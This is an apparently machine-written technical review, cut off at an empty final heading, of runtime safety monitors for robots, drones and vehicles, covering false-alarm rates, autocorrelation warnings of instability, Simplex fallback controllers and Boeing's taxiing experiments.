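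The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the response an alarm triggers, such as a brief slowdown or a full stop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this by saving the state of a simulated robot at points during a task, then replaying the task from those points with different responses. When the response was to stop and start again, the harm from needless restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping early once the false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, even with an idealised detector.

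### Waiting for more evidence

The usual remedy is to require more than one suspicious window before the robot acts. If it waits for two in a row, and errors in the two are independent, false alarms fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while detection falls only from 95 to 90 per cent. About 90 per cent of alarms are then real, but the robot drives on bad vision for one more second.

That calculation relies mainly on the assumption that false alarms in successive windows are independent. If low sun causes a false alarm, the sun will still be low a second later and can cause another. If half of all false alarms repeat in the next window, the share of alarms that are real rises only to about 15 per cent.

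Cai and Koutsoukos accumulate evidence more finely, using a martingale. One version starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value. For ordinary pictures, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the multiplier average exactly 1. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, while one of 0.005 multiplies it by 7. If the pictures are ordinary and independent, the total has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. Starting from 1, three frames at 0.005 take it past 100, as do six at 0.05. A thin film of dust that holds p at 0.25 never changes the total. Cai and Koutsoukos average over many versions so that they do not depend on one choice of multiplier, and they set the alarm level by experiment because real frames are not independent.

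The monitor was tested on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle in rain. The car's distance-estimating network had been trained only on light rain, and in one run with heavier rain its error grew from about half a metre to nearly 11 metres, causing a collision. The monitor detected the problem in all 92 runs with heavier rain and gave at most two false alarms in 108 runs with light rain. Detection took an average of 12 to 21 frames, depending on the settings, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. A car travelling at 95 kilometres an hour covers 16 to 28 metres in that time. The supply robot would cover a metre at most, so it can wait for far more evidence than a car can.

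Detection also takes longer when nobody knows what the failure will look like. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a detector that raises an alarm when a running sum of prediction errors passes a limit. The average delay was 8.2 steps when the detector had a correct model of the errors after the change and 12.4 steps when it had none, though the false-alarm rate stayed stable. The delay for an unanticipated disruption was therefore about 50% longer, which is fairly encouraging.

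### Comparing monitors on real robots

Most papers compare a new monitor with a few others on data the researchers chose. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares seven monitors on the same recordings of a real robot arm performing three tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5.

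| Monitor | Main signal | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Spread of proposed actions | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| ACCEL | Uncertainty in generating actions | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| RND | Unusual inputs | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| LogpZO | Unusual inputs | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| FIPER | Unusual inputs and action uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | Policy's internal activations | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
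| ReAP | Current picture and predicted result of the next action | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

ReAP came first or tied for first on every task, but its developers ran the comparison. The other monitors' uneven results are more informative. FIPER was no better than guessing on cloth but tied for best on cubes, so a monitor's score on one task is a poor basis for choosing it for another. ReAP and SAFE-MLP also learn from recorded failures, which helps when new failures resemble the recorded ones but may help less otherwise.

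Earlier simulations by Liu and colleagues showed a trade-off between early detection and accuracy. One uncertainty-based monitor gave its first alarm, on average, 16 per cent of the way through a failed attempt, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53. FIPER, tested with a different policy, reached 0.81, but its first alarm came 81 per cent of the way through (counting a miss as 100 per cent). The monitors also differed in computing time. Each STAC check took 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own computation, which takes 67 milliseconds by itself.

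Balanced accuracy has a serious flaw as a measure of early warning. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors against a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than successful ones usually do. The clock does very well because many experiments end an attempt when it succeeds but let failures run to a time limit. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER, one of the monitors, scored 0.71. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. Among attempts at the block task still running at a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER scored 0.53.

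A timer is a legitimate safety device, and the supply robot should have one, but it can't detect a dirty lens. Li and colleagues found that time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit to later alarms, largely avoided the problem, and their clock never significantly beat FIPER on it. Liu and colleagues use a version of it as their main measure, and ReAP scored highest on that version in two of the three real tasks. Li and colleagues also ran 1,248 new simulated attempts to test how much camera images help when the robot's state and actions are already known. The gain was real but tiny, about a sixth of what they had decided in advance would be useful. They conclude that vision has not been shown to give useful early warning of failure.

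### A monitor that triggers recovery

In those comparisons, the alarms did not change what the robot did. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) connected a monitor to a working robot and let it trigger recovery. They trained the monitor in two stages because recordings of robots at work are plentiful but labelled failures are scarce. First, they trained networks on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 tasks. The networks learned to predict features of future images from the robot's state and commands, to infer the commands from changes between images, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. They then fine-tuned the monitor on a small set of attempts that people had labelled with the task phase, any failure and the moment of completion.

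In use, the monitor receives only the written instruction and the last eight sets of camera images. In about 0.2 seconds, it outputs the current phase, the probability of failure and the probability that the task is complete. Training penalises predictions that flicker between phases. Separate software uses the outputs to decide whether to continue or start a recovery procedure that engineers wrote in advance.

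In the real-world test, one robot arm picked up a reel and handed it to a second arm, which put it in a box. There were 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 of those, completing 35 trials in all. The monitor triggered no false recoveries. In 40 simulated trials of a sorting task, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11.

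The study by Ajith and colleagues provides some of the more direct evidence that a learned monitor can make a robot more resilient, because it follows failures through to recovery. But the samples are small. The monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 59 to 96 per cent. It had no false triggers in 40 trials, which is compatible with a rate of up to 7 per cent per trial, and that would be too high for the stop-and-restart robot in *RESCUE*. Failures were also common, at nearly one for every two trials, and the base-rate problem would be much worse on a robot that failed once in a thousand. The study reports no trials without the monitor, so it is uncertain how much the monitor contributed.

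On a separate set of recordings, the monitor recognised phases well but was weaker at detecting failures. Failure detection was measured by average precision, which falls as false alarms mix with real ones. When trained on 52 labelled attempts, the monitor scored 46 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a competing model. With 100 labelled attempts, it scored 72 per cent, higher than the competing model.

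Reel packing was in both sets of training data, so the test covers a familiar task. Because RoboMonitor relies only on cameras, dirt on a lens could degrade both the monitor and the policy it checks.

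## Detecting loss of stability from a machine's own movements

A monitor that reads only the motors is unaffected by dirt on a lens. If a wheel bearing on the supply robot wears out, the steering software corrects each wobble and the robot stays on the track, so its position looks normal until the corrections stop working. The motor signals may change much earlier because they record those corrections. A group at Delft University of Technology has developed a warning sign for this kind of gradual decline and tested it mostly on drones. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers look for signs that a lake or a fishery is close to collapse.

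### Why a less stable machine recovers more slowly

A feedback controller measures how far the machine is from where it should be and pushes it back. In the simplest case, each measured deviation z depends on the one before:

z(t + 1) = a × z(t) + noise.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) explain in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* that 1 − a is the share of the deviation that disappears in each step. Suppose a stone knocks the robot 10 centimetres off its line. After two steps, the robot is still 2.5 centimetres off if a is 0.5, and 8.1 centimetres off if a is 0.9.

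In this model, a is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the next. As recovery slows, each measurement differs less from the last, so a approaches 1. Researchers call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". The deviations also get larger. With the same noise, their typical size roughly doubles as a goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

Control engineers describe the same change with eigenvalues, numbers calculated from the combined equations of the machine and its controller. Each part of a small disturbance grows or shrinks over time as e^(λt), where λ is the real part of the corresponding eigenvalue. In a stable system, every λ is negative. The eigenvalue whose λ is closest to zero is called dominant because its part of the disturbance lasts longest. As the system nears instability, this λ approaches zero, and once it is positive, disturbances grow.

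van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, a preprint, give the example of a weight on a damped spring, with a slow motor that pushes the weight back to its resting place. The gain K sets how hard the controller pushes for a given deviation. Their equations imply that the slowest oscillation halves about every 2.4 seconds when K is 1 and every 8 seconds when K is 3. Above 4.59 it grows, because the motor is still pushing one way when the weight has already swung back. In their simulations, the autocorrelation rose with each increase in K.

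The preprint also reports the disk margin, a standard measure of how much the strength and timing of the feedback can change before the system becomes unstable. The margin shrank as K increased, as it should. But the preprint gives a margin of zero at a gain of 3, which must be a mistake, since the equations allow about 0.6 seconds of extra delay at that gain.

### How to compute the indicator

Nobody has an accurate model of a machine with unknown damage, so its eigenvalues are hard to calculate. The autocorrelation needs only measurements. van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, give this procedure:

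1. Choose a signal that reflects the controller's actions, such as the force from a motor or the speed of a propeller.
2. Choose a frequency Fm below which most normal control takes place. From each sample, subtract the average of the last D samples, where D is at most Fs/(4Fm) and Fs is the number of samples per second. This step, called detrending, removes slow and deliberate movements.
3. Compute the lag-1 autocorrelation over the last W samples, where W is at least 8D, and repeat as new samples arrive.

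Their simulated drone takes 250 samples a second, and they set Fm at about 20 Hz. D can then be at most 250/(4 × 20) = 3.125, so they use D = 3 and W = 24. The 24-sample window lasts just under a tenth of a second, or about two cycles at 20 Hz.

Choosing Fm takes some judgement. The drone's controller could follow commands up to about 25 Hz, but its motors began to lag above 10 Hz, so 20 Hz was a compromise. Choosing 10 Hz would have doubled both D and W. Because the settings affect the result, a reading is useful only when compared with readings from the same machine, in good condition, with the same settings.

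The sampling rate also affects the indicator. Many machines lose stability by oscillating, and a steady oscillation at frequency f, sampled at rate Fs, has a lag-1 autocorrelation of cos(2πf/Fs), which is not always near 1. At 500 samples a second, it is 0.97 for an oscillation at 20 Hz but only 0.31 at 100 Hz. A fast enough vibration could therefore lower the indicator as the machine became less stable, and the procedure does not address this possibility.

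### A pendulum on a cart

The first test used a simulated pole balanced upright on a moving cart. The controller predicts the next 0.8 seconds, works out the best series of pushes, applies the first and recalculates. Van Beers and colleagues multiplied the toppling effect of gravity by a factor d and ran 100 simulations with measurement noise at each value of d.

| Destabilising factor d | Median autocorrelation | Mean error in the pole's angle | Runs in which the pole fell |
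|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.17° | 0% |
| 1 (normal) | 0.74 | 0.14° | 0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.16° | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.59° | 0% |
| 3 | Not given | 31° | 98% |

At a factor of 2, the autocorrelation had already risen, but the tracking error was still close to normal. The error was even slightly lower than at 0.5, where gravity topples the pole less strongly, so an operator watching it would have had no reason to worry. At 2.5, the error was more than four times its normal value, and a simple check on the angle would have worked as well.

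A second experiment used a lighter cart, which made the pole and cart move too fast for the controller to regulate well. Reducing the cart's mass from 2 kilograms to 0.2 raised the autocorrelation from 0.71 to 0.79, and the pole fell in 1 of 100 runs. At 0.1 kilograms, the pole fell in every run with measurement noise but stayed up without it. The lightest cart was therefore stable in principle but could not withstand ordinary disturbances, and withstanding them is closer to what resilience means in practice.

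Together, the two experiments show how hard it would be to choose an alarm threshold. An alarm at 0.80 would have missed the 0.2-kilogram cart, which sometimes failed, and would have gone off at a factor of 2.5, where the pole never fell. The normal cart also scored 0.74 in the first experiment, where it started 10 centimetres out of place, but 0.71 in the second, where it started in position. That difference is more than half the rise between factors 1 and 2.

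Individual estimates also vary considerably around the medians. A single window of 32 samples, the length used here, gives an autocorrelation with a standard error of roughly 0.12. To distinguish 0.74 from 0.79 with confidence, a monitor would have to average about a hundred separate windows, which takes half a minute. That is fast enough to detect a worn bearing but much too slow to warn of an imminent drone crash.

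### Flights with a damaged propeller

van Beers and colleagues then simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and reduced the thrust of one of them. The drone could hover even with 90 per cent of that propeller's thrust gone. With 80 per cent gone, it lost control in every attempt to fly a figure of eight. The indicator rose with the loss of thrust during hovering, so the simulated drone gave a warning without having to try the dangerous manoeuvre.

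For the real flights, the researchers cut pieces off the blades of one rear propeller. They estimated the lost thrust from how much faster the motor had to turn to keep the drone hovering. At each of three levels of damage (none, about 14.5 per cent and 21.5 per cent), the drone made five hovering flights and five figure-of-eight flights at 2.5 metres per second.

At 21.5 per cent damage, the drone crashed in three of the five figure-of-eight flights and repeatedly climbed out of control in the other two. Hovering had revealed this level of damage through a clearly higher autocorrelation. At 14.5 per cent damage, the hovering values looked the same as those of an undamaged drone. In the figure of eight, the autocorrelation was higher than normal, although the drone followed its path well.

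A hovering check beforehand would have grounded the drone that later crashed and passed the one that completed the route. Both decisions would have been right for this route at this speed, but a faster route might have been too much for the drone with 14.5 per cent damage, and hovering would not have shown this. The indicator describes stability in the current manoeuvre, so an operator may have to test the drone in something closer to a harder manoeuvre to learn whether it would remain stable. It's also unclear how often a hovering check would be right, because the tests used one drone and five flights per condition.

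The real drone failed with far less damage than the simulated one. The researchers had expected a difference because damaged blades shake the drone and the simulation leaves out this vibration. An engineer who relied on the simulation alone would have greatly overestimated how much damage the drone could survive, which is a good reason to use an indicator based on measurements from the real machine.

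### A larger set of flights

*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2025 preprint, provides more flight data, from 247 autonomous flights with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to one propeller. These percentages describe damage to the blades, not lost thrust. For each flight, the researchers took the median autocorrelation of each propeller's speed.

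A value picked at random from the flights with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With 15 per cent damage, the figure was 76 per cent. The values rise with damage, but they overlap too much for a single flight's reading to be a good alarm at either level. Part of the overlap comes from pooling all four propellers, because most of the rise was in the damaged one. The researchers pooled them because an operator would not know which propeller was damaged. They also treated the four values from a flight as independent, although the same wind and manoeuvre affect all four, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

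In wind from a large fan, 10 per cent damage was hard to distinguish from the effect of the wind, but 15 per cent damage could still be detected. The researchers also flew a similar drone with different control software, which relied less on the sensors that vibration disturbs. It could hover with 55 per cent damage, whereas the first drone could not fly stably with 30 per cent. Damage tolerance therefore depends heavily on the software, and a threshold set for one controller may be wrong for another, even on nearly identical hardware.

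The indicator also picked up differences that nobody had introduced on purpose. Damage to a rear propeller raised it more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sat towards the back and the rear motors had to work harder. This could help maintenance technicians notice that something has changed before they know what. But the indicator does not identify the cause or show how close the drone is to losing control. If a drone was already close to instability when its owner recorded the normal readings, the indicator may rise only a little further before the drone crashes.

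### Turning the indicator into an alarm

Unlike the two sets of propeller experiments, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) produced an alarm threshold. It applies to drones whose own controllers drive them into growing oscillations. The detector compares recent autocorrelation values with those from healthy flights and with those expected near loss of control. It combines the comparisons into a probability and raises an alarm at 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the drone. The researchers chose these thresholds by trying a range of settings.

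To estimate the time left, the detector runs over short, medium and long stretches of recent data. As the drone deteriorates, the detector reacts first on the short stretch, and the delay before it reacts on the next one indicates how fast the drone is getting worse. The forecasts reached up to 0.9 seconds ahead. On the smallest drone they averaged 0.44 seconds, which is a long time for a controller that updates 4,000 times a second.

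Across recordings from four drones, the method caught 90 of 91 losses of control. In the remaining case, the alarm came before the dangerous manoeuvre began. The researchers caused most of these losses deliberately by making two of the drones spin very fast until they tumbled. The other two drones flew away on their own, eight times in all, and the method caught every case with the alarm threshold used for one of the spinning drones. This is fairly strong evidence that the signal carries over between machines. The timing carried over less well, with average errors of 3.1 seconds on one of the drones that flew away and 0.7 seconds on the other.

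The detector's main weakness is false alarms. It raised an alarm in 5 of the 31 flights that did not end in loss of control. If one flight in a thousand were heading for loss of control, that rate would produce about 160 false alarms for each real one. Some of the five alarms may have reflected real danger, though. One came while the drone's propeller speeds were oscillating in a way that often led to a flyaway, and *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* points out that a system near a tipping point can still return to its original state.

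The researchers worked from recorded flights, and their method does not choose a corrective action, so it is still untested whether a half-second warning would be enough to save a drone.

### Sudden faults and learned controllers

Critical slowing down occurs when a system approaches instability gradually or in steps, so it can't warn of sudden failures such as a propeller snapping off or the drone hitting a wall. Some slow faults may also call for a different signal. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) track the growing gap between a drone's predicted and observed movements, aiming to catch small sensor biases and timing irregularities before the flight path changes. Unlike autocorrelation, their method needs a prediction of how the drone should move.

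None of the controllers in the September 2026 paper by van Beers and colleagues was learned. The pendulum's controller optimised its pushes using equations of motion, and the drone's adjusted its motors by a conventional control method. The procedure does not require a conventional controller, so engineers could apply it to a trained network's motor commands. However, the theory describes small disturbances around a steady state, where a slightly larger deviation produces a slightly stronger correction. A trained network may instead switch abruptly between actions after a tiny change in its input, and the autocorrelation might give no warning of the switch.

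A learned component can also be wrong while the machine is steady. A robot that mistakes a smear for track may drive smoothly into a ditch while the autocorrelation of its movements stays normal, so it still needs a monitor for its perception.

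## Switching to a fallback

An alarm about a dirty lens or a worn bearing helps only if something safer can take control. For learned components, engineers usually arrange this with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that can't be fully verified with a simple, verified one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while a machine was running. Engineers later began using it with deep learning.

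### The parts of a Simplex design

A Simplex design has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well and is in charge most of the time
- a safe controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which tracks the state of the machine and its surroundings
- a switching rule, which decides from the monitor's output which controller is in charge

In the supply robot, the untrusted controller steers using the camera. The safe controller drives slowly to the next stopping place using wheel odometry, and detects obstacles with the ultrasonic sensor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, which does not make the controller itself any easier to verify.

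Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, the "wrapper" approach mentioned earlier. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain but not of the pilot, detected that the F-16 was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

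Because of this independence, engineers who change the untrusted controller don't have to verify the safety mechanism again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This applies to a monitor that reads only position and speed, but one that relies on the image model's own uncertainty has to be verified again when that model changes.

Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the untrusted controller. A bad controller would trigger the fallback constantly, and each time the fallback could fail. Some designs reduce the disruption by changing the untrusted controller's command only as much as safety requires, for instance by capping a car's speed without changing its steering.

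### Recoverable states

The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed, which is usually well before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, such as every state in which a car is not touching a wall. The safe set contains only the states from which a given controller can keep the system within the rules indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

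When the controller in question is the fallback, the safe set is the set of recoverable states. If C is the constraint set and R the recoverable set, then R lies inside C, and once the fallback takes over at time t₀,

x(t₀) ∈ R implies x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the state of the machine at time t. The software checks the state only at intervals, so it has to switch whenever the next command might carry the machine out of R before the next check.

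R depends on the fallback. On the earlier estimate, the supply robot can travel about 86 metres by odometry before it leaves the track. If dust covers the lens 100 metres from the nearest stopping place, creeping there would fail, even though the robot is in the middle of the track and breaking no rule. Stopping on the spot would still work. A better fallback makes R larger, which lets the untrusted controller keep control for longer. The viability kernel is the largest R that any controller could achieve.

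Finding the boundary of R is the difficult part of the design. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one way to do it while the vehicle is moving. The software computes every position the vehicle could reach in the near future and switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

Engineers can also relax the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. Before accepting each new command, the supply robot might compute and check a complete stopping plan, keeping the last plan that passed in case the next one fails. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though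 the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach makes more capable fallbacks possible, but the proof applies to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from its model.

### How fog changes the safe speed

A road vehicle shows the arithmetic better than the supply robot, which can stop almost at once. Suppose that the vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), brakes at 5 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds to start braking after an obstacle comes into range. The distance it needs to stop is

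d = v × t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

If fog cuts the range of reliable detection to 25 metres, a stationary obstacle comes into range when it is already too close. The vehicle brakes as designed and hits it at about 7 metres per second. A switch triggered by the obstacle would therefore come too late, so the monitor has to respond to the fog. The highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within 25 metres is the solution of

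0.5v + v²/10 = 25, which gives v ≈ 13.5 metres per second.

The vehicle can therefore keep driving through this fog at 90% of its normal speed. The safe speed is lower still if the road is wet, which is likely in fog, or if the software waits an extra second to confirm that an obstacle is real.

| Reliable detection range | Safe speed, dry road | Wet road (braking at 3 m/s²) | Dry road, one second of extra delay |
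|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15.0 m/s | 12.0 m/s | 11.4 m/s |
| 25 m | 13.5 m/s | 10.8 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.8 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 5.0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 0 m | Stop | Stop | Stop |

At 25 metres, the extra second reduces the vehicle's speed more than the fog did. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, as the earlier calculations on monitors showed, but the vehicle has to drive more slowly to allow time for the wait.

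The same figures set a deadline for the monitor. If the vehicle could see 60 metres before it entered a sudden bank of fog, it has already established that the next 60 metres are free of stationary obstacles. Anything beyond that will come into range at 25 metres, so the vehicle has 35 metres in which to slow down. The braking delay and the braking itself use about 12 of them. At full speed, the vehicle covers the remaining 23 metres in about a second and a half, and the monitor must detect the fog in that time. There is no such margin if a pedestrian steps into the road after the fog closes in.

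Reduced operation suits a partial loss of ability if the vehicle can still calculate a safe speed. A full stop is for when no speed is safe, or when the vehicle can't calculate a safe speed because it can't tell how far it can see.

### When to switch back

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found relatively little work on returning control to the untrusted controller. Their design does so, and also retrains the untrusted controller after it makes a potentially unsafe move. They tested it on systems including an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing an obstacle field.

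Permanent fallback is tolerable during a test flight but not for a vehicle that meets fog every week. Switching back as soon as the alarm stops works badly near the threshold. If the detection range wavers between 29 and 31 metres, a vehicle that slows down when the range is below 30 metres and speeds up when it is above 30 will keep changing speed, which unsettles the driver behind it. Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable even when each of its controllers is stable by itself.

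Engineers usually prevent repeated switching between modes with two thresholds, an arrangement called hysteresis. The vehicle might slow down when the range falls below 30 metres and speed up only when the range exceeds 35. They can also add a waiting time, so that the range has to stay above 35 metres for ten seconds before the vehicle speeds up. As a result, the vehicle sometimes drives slowly when it could safely go faster. The waiting time should apply only to the return to normal mode. If the vehicle also had to spend ten seconds in normal mode before it could fall back again, it could not react to a second bank of fog during that time.

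Slow driving gives a weak image model more time to get things right, so the monitor's alarms may stop while the lens is still dirty and start again at full speed. A lack of alarms is therefore not always a good reason to return control to the model. It is safer to keep the model running in the background, compare its output with another source, and return control once the two have agreed for a while. An engineer might also keep the robot in slow mode after a third fallback in an hour until a technician has looked at it.

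### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering an aircraft on the ground, for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller then steers towards the line. Ellis and colleagues cite Boeing's work in the programme as an example of runtime monitoring in a flight simulator. Around 2020, other teams built fallbacks for the same taxiing problem.

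*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described the design from the aerospace company Collins, which had three commands, NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's offset from the centreline without the neural network. One added up velocities from satellite navigation, another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third added up measured accelerations. The software used the estimate with the highest confidence. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input images resembled its training data, and its output determined when the aircraft could recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT.

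The command depended on where the aircraft was and where it would be when it stopped, so the rule tested whether the aircraft's state was recoverable. SLOW shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some needless stops on the runway. For the demonstration, which Collins Aerospace ran on Boeing's taxiing platform, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

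Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned their switching rule from 500 simulated runs. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. Their first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised most of its alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. The aircraft still left the runway in many runs near the markings 1,000 feet along it, where skid marks hid the centreline, so a second monitor also used skid marks. After ten time steps over them, this monitor switched to a safe controller, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor returned control to TaxiNet once the marks ended.

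That is a complete cycle of fallback and recovery, but Torfah and colleagues illustrate it with example runs and give no success rate. Their safe controller was also a simple program imitating a human, and a real pilot would need time to notice the alert and take over. The example does show that a full stop can leave a machine stuck. An aircraft that halted on the skid marks would keep receiving the same confusing image, so if it had to wait for a clearer one before moving, it would never leave.

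Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, worked on a similar uncrewed aircraft from an unnamed industrial partner. They built a statistical model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that it would be more than 2 metres off the centreline, both now and over the next two seconds. They chose two seconds because the aircraft could leave the runway about two seconds after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability reached 30 per cent, the software no longer treated the taxiing as assured and chose between continuing, slowing and stopping. The 30 per cent threshold was an engineering judgement that balanced the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often.

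In one simulated test under an overcast midday sky, the neural network's own estimates revealed only 1 per cent of the occasions when the aircraft was too far off the line. The statistical model detected 99 per cent of them, but it also rejected 20 per cent of acceptable positions, so the aircraft would often have slowed or stopped unnecessarily.

Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated taxiing and runway-safety systems based on machine learning on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, with the European Union's aviation regulator at a NASA airfield. The fallback is still a person, since pilots using the new taxi features would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot in flight (Boeing, 2025).

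### The aircraft standard

Civil aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which lists the components of a run-time assurance system and gives requirements for setting its safe boundaries. It covers functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf ones. The 2017 edition covered only the flight of uncrewed aircraft. According to Cofer, the standard aimed to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that good monitors would let a manufacturer change the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper on the thinking behind a later revision (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), but that falls well short of acceptance by the agency.

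ASTM's standard describes run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. This could mislead a buyer, because the standard also requires the monitor, the fallback and the other safety components to meet whatever level of design assurance the aircraft's safety assessment calls for. The verification work moves from the learned component to the parts around it, which reduces the total work only if those parts are simpler. Cofer lists this as a potential problem and asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation and a painted line give other ways to measure the same offset, but the case for Simplex is much weaker for recognising a pedestrian.

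### A humanoid that stops walking to keep its balance

A two-legged robot would fall over if it cut its motors, so it needs a different fallback. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a trained balancing policy as the fallback for a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Whenever a monitor estimates that a fall is becoming likely, the balancing policy takes over from the walking policy and runs until the robot is standing still. Neither policy is verified, so this design lacks the simple, trusted controller that Simplex relies on.

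Nobody can write down the recoverable states of such a machine, so the researchers trained a neural network in simulation to recognize them. The network's score runs from −1 to 1, and a low score means the balancing policy should bring the robot to a steady stance within three seconds. A second score measures how unfamiliar the robot's current state is. The fallback starts if the first score exceeds −0.2 or the second exceeds 0.2, so the monitor treats unfamiliar states as unrecoverable.

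Ordinary simulated runs rarely reach the edge of the recoverable set, so the researchers trained a separate policy to push the robot into unfamiliar states that it might still recover from. They then ran the balancing policy from those states and added the results to the training data. With this extra data, the monitor recognised 89 per cent of recoverable states in a test with hard pushes, up from 67 per cent.

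They then pushed a simulated walking robot at random, in 4,096 trials at each level of severity. The table gives the results without pushes and at the most severe level, where a push lasted up to 0.3 seconds. The degraded walking policy had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

| Walking policy | Pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials in which the fallback started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
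| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | Severest | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | Severest | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

For the healthy policy, the monitor prevented about 134 of 500 falls at the most severe level. It predicted every fall that still happened, so preventing more would have required earlier detection or a better balancing policy. The fallback also started in at least 8 per cent of trials in which the robot would have stayed up anyway, though a brief pause does little harm to a walking robot. The degraded policy benefited much more, but largely because the robot stopped walking in more than nine out of ten trials.

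In the most severe tests with the healthy policy, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after the monitor's score reached 0.9, a near-certain prediction that balancing would fail. This warning time doesn't measure how long the balancing policy had to work. Feng and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to start a third mode that limits the harm from the fall, but they did not test one. Their demonstration on the physical robot is only qualitative.

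### Safe driving that fails the mission

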